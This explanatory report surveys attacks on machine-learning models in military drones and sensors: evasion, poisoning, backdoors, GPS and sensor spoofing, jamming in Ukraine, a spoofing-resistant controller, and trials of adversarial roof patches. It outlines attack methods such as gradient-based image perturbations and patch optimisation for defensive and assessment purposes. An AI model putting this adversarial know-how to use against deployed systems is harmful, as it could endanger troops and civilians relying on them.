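# Trusted and robust AI for unmanned sensors and autonomy in multi-domain military operations

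## Unmanned sensors, autonomy and attacks on machine learning

Armed forces use unmanned systems, which are vehicles and sensors with no person aboard, to watch roads, coasts and airspace. People steer some of them remotely, on-board software steers others, and many combine the two. A growing share of the work depends on machine learning, in which developers fit programs called models to large sets of examples instead of writing rules by hand. A model can pick out a vehicle in video, choose a path across rough ground or flag an intruder on a network. It can also fail, and in war an enemy has good reason to make it fail. Robustness and assurance therefore matter to the people who rely on it. Robustness is how well a system keeps its performance when conditions change or an adversary interferes. Assurance is the evidence and argument that the system will do what its users require, and the process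 of producing them.

### Why multi-domain operations lean on machines

Multi-domain operations combine military action on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) reproduces the US Army's current definition from a March 2025 field manual, in which commanders use Army and joint capabilities together to gain advantages, defeat enemy forces and consolidate gains. The definition in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Multi-Domain Operations and Digital Transformation* (2025) also includes non-military activities and adds the aim of converging effects "at the speed of relevance". For example, commanders might use a satellite image and a drone's video together to direct artillery on land against a coastal radar that threatens ships.

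The US Army developed the concept of multi-domain operations after the 2018 national strategy shifted its focus from violent extremists to Russia and China. Against such opponents, US forces would first have to penetrate layers of long-range missiles, artillery and air defences, which would make it hard to justify risking crews on reconnaissance alone. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019), sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory and the British Ministry of Defence, describes overlapping networks of remote and autonomous sensors that several allies share. It also outlines an unmanned headquarters of "virtual staff officers", located further forward than its manned counterpart.

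These sensors record more than people can review. According to *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report from the US think tank SCSP, Bob Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, launched Project Maven in 2017 because drones were producing video faster than analysts could process it. Maven's models detect and label objects in the footage, but the volume of detections has become a problem too. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over the imagery side of Maven. Its head, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told a conference in August 2024 that the rising number of detections was already slowing the computers, Breaking Defense (2024) reported. By May 2025 he was talking about using AI to sift the "millions" of detections that arrive each day, according to MeriTalk (2025).

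Time is also short. In remarks reported by Breaking Defense (2025), Whitworth said that Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, choosing and dismissing targets, or one every 3.6 seconds. He added that in a recent exercise one targeting cell had cut the time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes. The first figure is a goal and the second comes from the head of the agency that supplies the tool, so neither measures how good the decisions were.

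Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service object that nearly all multi-domain operations presuppose assured connectivity in combat. The Army replies that its wargames against peer opponents already assume denied, degraded and intermittent communications. If the Army is right, a drone that needs a constant radio link will often be useless, which is the strongest reason to run the model on the drone itself. The volume of data alone does not require onboard processing, since servers on the ground can sort video that has already arrived.

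### One drone, from camera to action and back

A small reconnaissance drone might patrol a road and report military vehicles, using a camera to record video and a satellite-navigation receiver to record where it took each frame. An adversary can corrupt both kinds of data without breaking into a computer. Camouflage, a decoy or a pattern on a vehicle's roof changes what the camera records, and spoofing, which means sending false signals that a sensor accepts as real, shifts the recorded position.

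A radio link carries the video to a ground station, or only the results if the model runs on board. Jamming can cut the link, and an adversary who gains access to it may read or replace the traffic. In a 2025 opinion article for The Forge, an Australian Defence website, Shaza Arif names communication links as a target, along with sensors and the places where forces store and label data.

The model labels each frame, for example as "armoured vehicle", and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. An adversary usually wants the label to be wrong but may settle for delaying it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes "energy-latency" attacks, in which the attacker submits inputs that make the model use extra time and power, both of which are scarce on a battery-powered aircraft.

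Once the model has scored a detection, software may report it automatically if the score is above 0.8, or an operator may look first. Operators tire, so an adversary who cannot hide a vehicle can still create so many false alarms that they miss it. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020), written by members of a working group across US defence and intelligence agencies, distinguishes between attackers who want to evade a model, attackers who want to make its answers unusable, and attackers who want to provoke a specific reaction in the larger system around it. The paper makes this distinction for network defence, but provoking a reaction is just as useful against a drone. If a drone always leaves its route to circle a suspected vehicle, an adversary can steer it by faking a vehicle.

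After the flight, the footage goes into an archive, people label it, and developers train the next version of the model on it. Shipp and colleagues criticise research on defences for concentrating on the finished model. They argue that every stage from data collection to deployment needs protection, since tampering at an early stage carries through to all the later ones. They want developers to know who has held the data and where the labels came from.

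Secure custody of training data may not be enough, because the enemy can sometimes contribute data without breaking in. Vassilev and colleagues describe how attackers sent millions of emails in an attempt to corrupt the model behind Gmail's spam filter. In this and the other real incidents they describe, the attackers relied on owners continuing to update a model with new inputs. A drone fleet that retrains on its own recordings would be open to similar attacks, because the enemy can strongly influence what the cameras record.

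Developers also usually adapt a model that somebody else has trained, using open-source libraries. A supplier of either, or someone who has compromised a supplier, can insert malicious behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack that manipulates only the random numbers used in training, yet lowers the model's performance on classes the attacker has chosen. They call designing models that withstand supply-chain poisoning "a critical open problem". Part of the difficulty is that training is random, so an inspector has no single correct result to compare against.

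### The main kinds of attack

The March 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks on predictive models by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. NIST posted a corrected file that April and in June noted one more error to fix in a future revision.

**Evasion** means altering an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, without changing the model. In one well-known experiment, researchers made a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. Evasion can also be crude and require little mathematics. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred images.

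**Poisoning** means altering training data so that the resulting model fails in a way the attacker wants. If someone with access to the drone's archive relabels pictures of missile launchers as lorries, a model trained on those pictures will tend to repeat the mistake. Poisoning can degrade a model's performance overall or change its answers only on a few inputs the attacker chooses.

A **backdoor**, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears. BadNets, the first demonstration, used a form of poisoning in 2017. It added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a target class, so the classifier learned to put any image with the patch into that class. The attacker normally needs access to both the training process and the scene where the trigger has to appear, though control of the training code can replace control of the data.

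**Privacy attacks** extract information about a model or its training data and need not cause any errors. In membership inference, the attacker determines whether a particular record was in the training data. For a reconnaissance model, this could show the attacker that an opponent has photographs of a certain vehicle or site. In model extraction, the attacker tries to recover the model's design or parameters, usually to prepare a stronger attack.

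How strong an attack can be depends a good deal on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internals. For example, an enemy who recovers a crashed drone and copies the model from its memory can calculate how each pixel of an image affects the model's error, then look for a small change that produces the wrong label. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs, like someone who uploads altered files to an online malware scanner and records the results. Vassilev and colleagues describe a range of "gray-box" cases between the two, such as an attacker who knows the type of model but not its parameters.

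An attacker can evade a classifier with only black-box access, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to develop an attack, and then try that attack on the real target. This often succeeds because different models tend to draw similar boundaries between classes. The substitute is probably the more realistic route on a battlefield, where an attacker cannot drive a lorry under a hostile drone a thousand times and read the classifier's confidence scores. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical and treat white-box attacks mainly as a worst-case test. White-box attacks deserve more weight for equipment that regularly falls into enemy hands than they would get in a commercial data centre.

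### Natural failure and deliberate attack

Models also fail when no enemy is present. Fog hides a vehicle, a lens gets dirty, or a model trained on desert imagery is used in snow. Preece and Cerutti list noisy, incomplete and erroneous data and opponents who try to deceive algorithms as separate features of multi-domain operations. Vassilev and colleagues make the same distinction and leave ordinary inaccuracy out of their taxonomy. The two problems need different tests, although they can be hard to separate in the field because an enemy may wait for fog before attacking.

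An average test score is an answer to the first problem. Evaluators collect inputs that resemble the expected conditions, run the model on them and count the correct answers. If the sample is fair, the score estimates how often the model will be right under those conditions. Write *f* for the model, *x* for an input and *y* for its correct label. The score then estimates

P[ *f*(*x*) = *y* ]

for inputs that nature supplies, so to speak, at random. Against evasion the relevant quantity is a different one:

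P[ *f*(*x*′) = *y* for every *x*′ that the adversary can make out of *x* ].

A model's accuracy under attack can never be higher than its accuracy on unaltered inputs, because the adversary can always leave the input alone, and it can be far lower. A model that is right on 98% of 10,000 test images is wrong on 200 of them, and in ordinary use such errors are scattered over many flights. But an enemy who finds a paint scheme that causes errors will put it on every vehicle in the column, so the errors can occur together.

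Vassilev and colleagues note that standard performance measures usually reveal poisoning that degrades the whole model. Backdoor poisoning, however, affects only inputs that contain the trigger, so a compromised model can score as well as a clean one if the evaluators' images do not contain it.

Evaluators include attacks in their tests, but a pass shows only that the model withstood the attacks they tried. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that looked sound against weak attacks and failed against stronger ones. One team bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and another circumvented 13 defences by tailoring its attacks to each one. Some techniques give mathematical guarantees, but only within limits, such as changes to the input below a stated size. The techniques that have held up best also tend to reduce accuracy on clean data or require a great deal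 of computing. A buyer who picks the model with the highest average score may therefore choose one that is easier to fool.

### Two things called "cyber"

The word "cyber" has two meanings in this field. It can describe the type of data a model reads. Models in the cyber domain work on software files, network traffic and system logs, for instance to decide whether a program is malware, while models in the media domain work on images, video and audio, which people can also see or hear. (These domains are unrelated to the five domains of multi-domain operations.) "Cyber" can also refer to computer intrusion, which is a way to reach any type of model. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to older computer security taxonomies and limit their own taxonomy to attacks that exploit how models learn from data.

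Using a cyber intrusion to attack a model is different from attacking a model that works in the cyber domain. A spy who breaks into a server and swaps the labels on aerial photographs uses a cyber intrusion to poison a media-domain model. A criminal who rewrites a malicious program until a detector classifies it as harmless has attacked a cyber-domain model without yet breaking into anything. Unmanned operations are exposed to both kinds of attack, since the drone carries an image model and the network behind it may rely on models that detect intruders.

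In *Trusted AI in the Cyber Domain*, Ritu Chadha writes that multi-domain operations increasingly rely on unmanned sensors and autonomy, while researchers still understand little about the robustness of AI in general. The one-page poster is from Peraton, a US defence contractor, for NDIA's *2024 Pacific Operational Science & Technology (POST) Conference* (2024), a defence-industry meeting in Honolulu. Chadha says discussion of attacks has dealt mostly with the media domain, and that similar attacks in the cyber domain are "just a matter of time". The good news, she says, is that such attacks are "much harder" to perform on models that process cyber data than on images.

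Her reason is sound, within limits. Someone attacking an image model can change pixels slightly and still have a picture of the same thing. A cyber model commonly works on features, which are numbers that software derives from a file or from traffic. The attacker has to change the raw file so that it yields the numbers the attack needs while the program still does what it did before. Specialists call this the gap between feature space and problem space. Vassilev and colleagues report the same obstacle in network data, where methods developed for images, if applied without further care, produce examples that could not exist as real traffic.

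Attacks on cyber models have already happened, so Chadha's phrase "just a matter of time" does not fit the record well. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers demonstrated evasion of spam filters in 2004, and that the first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted a system that generated signatures of computer worms. Both came years before the 2013 work that set off the wave of research on images. Researchers have since evaded commercial malware detectors, and somebody outside the laboratory poisoned a malware-classification service by submitting near-copies of a ransomware family. How much harder it is to attack cyber models remains open, because Chadha's poster gives no side-by-side measurement. Even if attacks are harder, defence is not necessarily easy. Shipp and colleagues found in 2020 that most defences that perform well in computer vision and spam filtering had only limited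 success in network defence. Experiments on malware and intrusion detectors could test how far the greater difficulty of attack helps the defender.

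## Jamming, spoofing and decoys against drones in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine use radio to attack each other's drones. Jamming means broadcasting strong noise on the frequencies a drone relies on, so that it loses its operator's commands, its satellite-navigation signal or both. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and US manufacturers, reports that Russia uses portable jammers to cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target, and larger equipment to disrupt much wider areas. Long-range drones also have to cross a strip of electronic-warfare systems about 60 km wide along the border. Ukrainian jammers frequently interfere with Ukraine's own drones too, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi,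 who commanded the country's Unmanned Systems Forces at the time.

Small first-person-view (FPV) drones are especially exposed to jamming because a pilot steers them by hand from live video and the jammer is often next to the target. Hills and buildings also block the radio signal in the last seconds of the approach, and CSIS reports link delays of two to three seconds, during which a lorry at 50 km/h travels about 28 to 42 metres. Software that finishes the approach on board helps with all of these problems, so pilots would have had reasons to want it even without jamming. Still, *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes electronic warfare as one of the main drivers of autonomy.

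A drone that loses satellite navigation also needs another way to find its position. Ukraine's defence ministry says that on-board software compares the roads, rivers and contours in the camera's view with stored satellite images (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system*, 2026). An industry representative told CSIS that some long-range drones use this matching to follow their planned routes, which usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. The method works only if the camera captures enough detail. Drones from Skydio, a US company whose older models had struggled against Russian jamming in 2022, could at first use camera navigation only below 30 metres, because the software found too few visual features higher up. Skydio later raised the limit to 300 metres.

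### Holding a target after the link fails

In the Ukrainian terminal guidance products that CSIS describes, a pilot usually flies the drone towards the area, finds a vehicle in the video and marks it. One program then follows the marked object from frame to frame while another controls the flight. Some systems let the pilot make small corrections while the radio link works, and the drone carries on if the link fails. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells this as a module with a camera and a small computer for about $50 to $100.

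A drone can defeat a portable jammer by locking on to its target well before it comes within the jammer's 300-metre range. CSIS puts the average distance for recognising a target at 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in the best conditions. Another product, VGI-9, also deals with jamming on the way to the target. The pilot switches on a mode that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone has passed through the jammed area.

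Tracking software can follow an object the pilot has marked without recognising what it is, so if it chases an inflatable tank, the decoy has fooled the pilot, who often sees only a poor analogue picture. But a drone depends on its recognition model when it has to find its target again after losing sight of it, or search an area that nobody can watch. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst interviewed by UNN, says that such software compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand a situation as an operator would. Another expert in the same article warns that a drone sent 200 km on its own could go wrong on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

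CSIS found that people still made the engagement decisions and that most systems did not find, select and attack targets on their own. The Hornet, a US-made loitering munition (a drone that searches an area and then dives on a target), is more autonomous. Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes says that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and leave the AI to direct them onto targets as they find them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, relaying BBC reporting). He adds that the system learned from thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment.

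### How many drones, and how many hits

CSIS reports that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that a target now often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The second figure follows from the first, so it isn't independent evidence. At a hit rate of 12%, a unit needs about eight drones per hit on average, and at 75% it needs 1.3. CSIS also describes the improvement as "three to four times", which is true only if the starting rate is 20%.

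Terminal guidance very probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because several things could inflate the reported gain. Some interviewees make the products. The study doesn't give the number of launches or compare similar missions, and units may save the better drones for easier conditions or better pilots. The study also reports that highly skilled pilots achieve hit rates of 30–50% by hand, so the improvement would be much smaller for them. A hit also means landing within a "reasonable radius", which may disable a tank without destroying it.

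Ukraine's use of AI-enhanced drones has grown quickly from a low base. CSIS counted 10,000 of them among the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine bought in 2024, or about 0.5%. The website Trench Art dates large-scale AI targeting to 2025 on FPV drones and 2026 on mid-range fixed-wing drones. A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions against targets inside Russia in three months, most of them with AI guidance (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). If the source is right, Ukraine used as many Hornets in those three months as it bought AI-enhanced drones of all types in 2024. The source gave no hit rate. The Russian state agency Tass quoted a Russian security source as saying that most Ukrainian drones fly pre-programmed routes, though such drones could still use AI guidance at the end of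 the flight.

Russia is also working on autonomy. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* identifies 705 AI-relevant components, such as processors and sensors, in Russian unmanned systems, but this count does not measure how often the software is used in flight or how often it works.

Official Ukrainian totals are larger, but they count hits by drones of every kind and do not include the number of drones launched. The website of the President of Ukraine reports nearly 820,000 targets struck by drones in one year. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov claimed more than 800,000 verified targets since the start of 2026, according to Glavnoe.in.ua's *Fedorov* (2026). At a hit rate of 75%, 820,000 hits would take about 1.1 million drones, and at 15% about 5.5 million.

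Individual accounts have the same gap. *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, a Gaze article relaying Reuters, describes a pilot who says he could never have hit a target about 20 km away without AI guidance. The article says the target "appeared to be" a Russian tank, a sensible caution given how many decoys are on the battlefield.

### Decoys, camouflage and tyres

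Radio jamming does not affect a camera, so a defender has to change what the camera sees. Both armies use inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and camouflage, according to a CSIS study. Its summary states that AI counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye, but its chapter on target recognition lists them among the most pressing problems and states that they confuse both algorithms and operators. Both accounts may be true at different times, because developers retrain the models on recent footage and the enemy then changes the disguise.

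Ukrainian companies favour small models that run on cheap chips and need little data, which makes retraining faster. At a CSIS event in September 2024, Gregory Allen, who directs the think tank's AI centre, relayed a colleague's view that models have to change every week because Russian tactics do. But fast retraining leaves less time to check whether the enemy has staged some of the training footage.

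Since 2023 Russia has also laid tyres on parked aircraft. Satellite images from that August show them on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2, an airbase that Ukrainian drones had attacked repeatedly. DroneXL (2024), citing the Barents Observer, reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of Tu-95s at Olenya in the Arctic. According to The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires*, a Russian Telegram channel posted a picture of a Su-34 strike aircraft covered in tyres without explaining the tyres.

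The purpose of the tyres placed on Russian bombers is inferred. The War Zone, a defence news site, argued in *Russia really is using tires to protect its bombers from attack* that tyres could break up an aircraft's infrared signature and so confuse missiles that match sensor images against stored ones. The timing is consistent with this explanation, as Ukraine had begun using a land-attack version of its Neptune missile, reportedly with an infrared imaging seeker, and had received British and French cruise missiles with seekers of that type.

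The War Zone later reported, in *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024), that the US military had confirmed its explanation, but the original statement was much narrower. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, made it on 13 September 2024 at the event where Allen spoke, transcribed in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024). She was explaining why troops need to be able to retrain models that sift through imagery. Her "classic unclassified example" was a plane seen from above with tyres on its wings, which she said "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane." She did not mention Russia or missile seekers in that passage, and she cited no test. She may well have had the Russian bombers in mind, but The War Zone made the connection to missiles.

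A scene-matching seeker compares its view with a stored picture of a particular place, whereas a classifier is trained to recognise aircraft in general, so tyres might fool one and not the other.

Some observers suggested instead that the tyres physically protect the aircraft from drones. The War Zone treats the Telegram channel's call for light shelters or canopies, rather than hardened ones, as evidence against this. That evidence is weak, because even a light roof might stop a small drone before it reached the wing, and the tyres could serve both purposes. SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* notes that Russia has not said whether the tyres work, and none of these accounts cites a trial comparing aircraft with and without them.

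Moore's argument about retraining time is stronger than the claim about missiles. She said that if retraining takes six months, the adversary can put something else on top of the plane the next day and break the model again. Russia has plenty of cheap options, including the bomber silhouettes it has painted on the tarmac at Engels-2 and a submarine silhouette with a fake sail structure at a naval base. Researchers calculate adversarial patches to mislead a particular model, but nothing in these pictures suggests that Russian crews needed to do the same. Other decoys imitate signals. According to Gluck (2022), in *Russia Deploys Missile Decoys in Ukraine*, US intelligence officials found in March 2022 that Iskander missiles released devices that emit radio signals and heat to mislead radars and interceptors.

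Jamming also loses its effect when the other side adapts. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Russian guided bombs became significantly more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian electronic warfare, and that researchers attribute the improvement to upgraded satellite navigation.

### How a false reading becomes a wrong turn

Combat reports are good evidence of such adaptation, since a photograph can show tyres on a wing, but they are poor evidence of why a drone missed. A drone may crash because of jamming, spoofing, wind or a software failure, and the wreck often lies on the enemy's side. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, warns that interference gets harder to distinguish from system failure as AI-enabled systems become more complex. To measure the effect of spoofing, researchers need experiments in which they know the drone's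 true position as well as the reported one.

*Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) divides a robot's software into three layers: perception, navigation and planning, and control. Perception turns sensor readings into an estimate of the robot's state, such as its position, speed and tilt. Planning chooses the next points on the route, and control sends commands to the motors. An error in the estimate carries through to planning and control even if both work perfectly.

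Take a drone that should hover at point *g* on a line from west to east. Its true position is *p*, and a spoofer adds a bias *b*, so the receiver reports *z* = *p* + *b*. In a simple design, the software predicts the position and corrects its prediction with each reading:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (*z* − prediction)

Here *K*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the reading gets. If the bias is steady and no other sensor reports position, the estimate eventually settles at *p* + *b* for any *K* above zero. The controller moves the drone until the estimate equals *g*, which happens when *p* = *g* − *b*. A receiver that reads 5 metres too far east therefore leaves the drone 5 metres too far west, even though the estimated position matches the target.

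Software can reject a sudden 5-metre jump in reported position, but a slow drift is harder to detect. If the bias grows by 0.1 metres a second and the receiver reports ten times a second, each reading adds only 1 cm of error, yet after a minute the drone is 6 metres off. Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *ARMOR* that methods which block dangerous commands do not help against such drift, because each command looks safe given the false position.

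Motion sensors are vulnerable too. Sound can disturb a drone's gyroscope, which measures rotation, and the drone may crash when it tries to correct a tilt it does not have. Researchers have also used electromagnetic signals to mislead magnetometers, and light to mislead optical-flow sensors, which measure movement over the ground. A drone that navigates by camera does not need satellites for navigation but still depends on its sensors. Sensor fusion, which combines several sensors so that one can check another, helps as long as the attacker has not corrupted too many of them.

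### ARMOR, a controller trained on false readings

Dash and colleagues, at the University of British Columbia and the University of California, Berkeley, trained a controller to keep a drone flying under such attacks. Canada's Department of National Defence partly funded the work. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. The controller was rewarded for getting close to its goal and penalized for tilting or moving abruptly.

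In the first stage, a teacher network received the drone's state and information that no real drone would have about which sensor was under attack, how large the bias was and how long it lasted. The teacher condensed this into 20 values with a measure of uncertainty, and the controller learned to fly from that summary alone. In the second stage, a student network received only the previous 200 time steps of sensor-derived data and learned to reproduce the teacher's summary and the resulting commands. This history is useful because a gradual bias shows up as a trend that a single reading cannot reveal. The student then replaced the teacher, and the controller stayed the same.

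The team compared ARMOR with two earlier methods. RARL trains a controller against a simulated opponent, and HRP switches between a learned controller and a conventional one. A mission succeeded if the drone finished within 5 metres of its goal. The table gives the share of missions that succeeded, with the share that crashed in brackets.

| Attack | ARMOR | RARL | HRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | 87% (0%) | 82% (0%) | 40% (50%) |
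| Gyroscope | 83% (0%) | 78% (0%) | 32% (60%) |
| Accelerometer | 83% (0%) | 80% (0%) | 30% (50%) |
| Magnetometer | 94% (0%) | 92% (0%) | 62% (15%) |
| Optical flow | 90% (0%) | 83% (0%) | 46% (30%) |
| Slowly growing navigation bias | 80.7% (0%) | 63.2% (18.4%) | 58.5% (22%) |
| Gyroscope, after training only on navigation attacks | 60% (0%) | 0% (60%) | not tested |
| Navigation, after training only on gyroscope attacks | 70% (5%) | 5% (70%) | not tested |

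ARMOR outperformed RARL by only two to seven percentage points against the five standard attacks, although it needed only about half as many training steps. Its lead was much larger against slow drifts and attacks that were missing from training. These results are probably the better guide to performance in war, since an enemy will not use only the attacks the developer trained against. Slow drift was still harder for ARMOR than the ordinary navigation attack, with an average position error of 3.2 metres compared with 0.1 metres.

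All of these results come from simulations of one quadcopter model in one physics simulator, with a software tool injecting the false readings. The simulated attacker worked intermittently from fixed locations, could not tamper with the drone's software and attacked for at most 60 seconds at a time. By comparison, a drone flying at 150 km/h would need 24 minutes to cross the 60 km strip of electronic warfare on the Russian border. Dash and colleagues leave the transfer to real aircraft for future work and acknowledge that attacks on several sensors at once are a weakness. After training on navigation attacks alone, ARMOR completed only half its missions when the gyroscope and accelerometer gave false readings together.

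## Altered images and objects that mislead drone cameras

The attacker in ARMOR's simulations fed false readings to a drone's position and motion sensors. An adversary can instead alter the image that the recognition model receives, or the scene in front of the camera. Researchers have repeatedly shown that small digital changes to an image can defeat such a model. It is much less certain that a printed pattern can hide a real vehicle from a drone, and two field trials published in 2021 and 2022 reached opposite results.

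### How an attacker finds the change

During training, developers adjust a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the correct ones. In an evasion attack the model stays fixed, and the attacker adjusts the image to increase the loss:

maximise *L*( *f*(*x* + *d*), *y* ) over *d*, subject to |*d*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every *i*

Here *L* is the loss and, as before, *f* is the model, *x* is the original image and *y* is its correct label. The change *d* has one entry for each colour value in the image, and *ε* is the size limit. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so with *ε* = 2 the altered image looks the same to a person.

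An attacker with white-box access can calculate the gradient, which measures how quickly the loss changes as each colour value rises. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step, raising each value by *ε* where the gradient is positive and lowering it by *ε* where the gradient is negative. Stronger methods take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

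Tiny changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A very simple model might multiply each colour value in an image by a weight and add up the results. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the values run from 0 to 1, the weights have a typical size of 0.1 and the limit on each change is 0.01, then changes that all push the total in the same direction can shift it by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 3.1. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically shifts the total by only about 0.06. Real networks are more complicated, but over small changes they behave enough like this model for the attack to work. *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Threat to NATO Missions* (Alhajjar, 2022) describes the noise that fools a classifier as "far from random".

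Images are well suited to this kind of attack because colour values vary almost continuously, the attacker can change each one separately, and any grid of values is still a valid image.

### What a printed pattern has to survive

An attacker who wants to change pixels directly has to reach the image somewhere between the camera and the model. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* that an adversary with such access to a computer network could probably do more damage in other ways. The team, mostly from the US research organisation RAND, concentrated on adversarial patches, which are printed or painted patterns placed in the scene to mislead an image-recognition model.

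Inside the patch the attacker can use any colour, but the rest of the image is out of reach, so the area of the patch replaces *ε* as the limit. The attacker also can't know exactly which image the drone will record. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, therefore looked for a pattern *P* that works across many photographs. In outline, they minimised

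average over images of [ highest objectness score with *P* in the scene ] + printing penalty + roughness penalty

An objectness score, between 0 and 1, is the detector's confidence that part of an image contains an object. Before scoring each image, the software randomly changed the pattern's size, rotation, brightness and contrast so that the pattern would not depend on one view. The printing penalty discourages colours a printer cannot reproduce, and the roughness penalty discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

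Distance is probably the hardest condition to meet. If a camera 30 metres up records a strip of ground 40 metres wide in an image 1,920 pixels across, a patch 1.2 metres wide covers about 58 pixels. With the same lens, the patch covers about 14 pixels from 120 metres and fewer than two from 1 km, too few to show any of the pattern. A zoom lens can restore the detail, but the attacker doesn't control which lens the drone uses. In one of Hartnett and colleagues' digital examples, shrinking either the patch or the background image to 89.5% of its size removed the effect entirely.

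Viewing angle matters because a flat patch on a roof looks shorter from the side. A drone looking down at 30 degrees below the horizontal sees it at half its true length. Sunlight can wash out the colours, and dust, trees and motion blur can hide part of the pattern. These conditions also make the vehicle itself harder to recognise, as Hartnett and colleagues found in the desert, so they hinder the defender as well as the attacker. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) cites work from 2024 showing that differences in how cameras process images strongly affect how stable a patch attack is.

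### Cars with patterns on their roofs

The trial by Du and colleagues was one of the first to test printed patches against an aerial detector, though it is now dated. The team, from two Australian universities, retrained YOLOv3, a widely used detector, on overhead pictures of cars. They put paper patterns of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of three cars and filmed them from a building at a height of 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres. In other runs they laid three strips, each 3.2 metres long, on the ground around a car, so an attacker would not have to modify the vehicle.

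With a roof patch, the average objectness score in the street fell to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. Movement made little difference for the white car (29% both moving and parked in the sun) and somewhat more for the grey one (34% moving, 25% parked). In the car park, scores ranged from 21% of normal for a blue car in the shade to 75% for a white car in the sun. The ground strips had worked better than roof patches in computer tests but did worse outdoors, with scores at 43% and 75% of normal. Woo and Lee suggest that this is because the strips depend on exact placement relative to the car, while a roof patch moves with it.

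The detector can still find a car whose score has dropped. If a car normally scores 0.9, a fall to 75% of that leaves it at about 0.67, above the team's detection threshold of 0.5, while a fall to 20% leaves it at 0.18. The conditions also favoured the attackers, who knew the detector completely and designed each pattern with hundreds of photographs of the street or car park where they would use it.

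They tested random patterns digitally but did not print any for comparison. In the digital tests, a random roof pattern lowered scores by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park, compared with 71% and 88% for the optimised patterns. Some of the effect outdoors may therefore have come simply from covering the roof.

Later work supports that suspicion. Woo and Lee's 2026 paper reports new digital tests on YOLOv3, in which an optimised roof patch cut average precision, a measure that combines missed vehicles and false alarms, from 56% to 6%. A random pattern of the same size cut it to 20%. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised pattern, but for the roof patch, most of it appeared with the random one. The paper's physical figures match those of Du and colleagues, whom it cites for them, so they do not come from a second field trial.

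Their conclusion about weather also depends on the measure. They advise against simulating rain, fog and snow while designing a patch because doing so made the patch less effective at lowering objectness scores. But patches designed with simulated weather lowered average precision slightly more than those designed without it in every comparison they report.

Other researchers proposed more methods between these two papers. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) describes patches for hiding aircraft. *CBA* (2023) presents a method that alters the background, and still describes physical attacks on aerial detection as "somewhat scarce".

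### A Jeep in the desert

Hartnett and colleagues used a drone to film a Jeep driving around a property in the Californian desert, with patches on the Jeep's roof or on the ground along its route. They recorded 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres), and "were unable to identify a single frame in which the patches worked as intended".

| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues |
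|---|---|---|
| Camera height | 40 m and 60 m | Mostly about 120 m |
| Detector | YOLOv3 | Four versions of Faster R-CNN |
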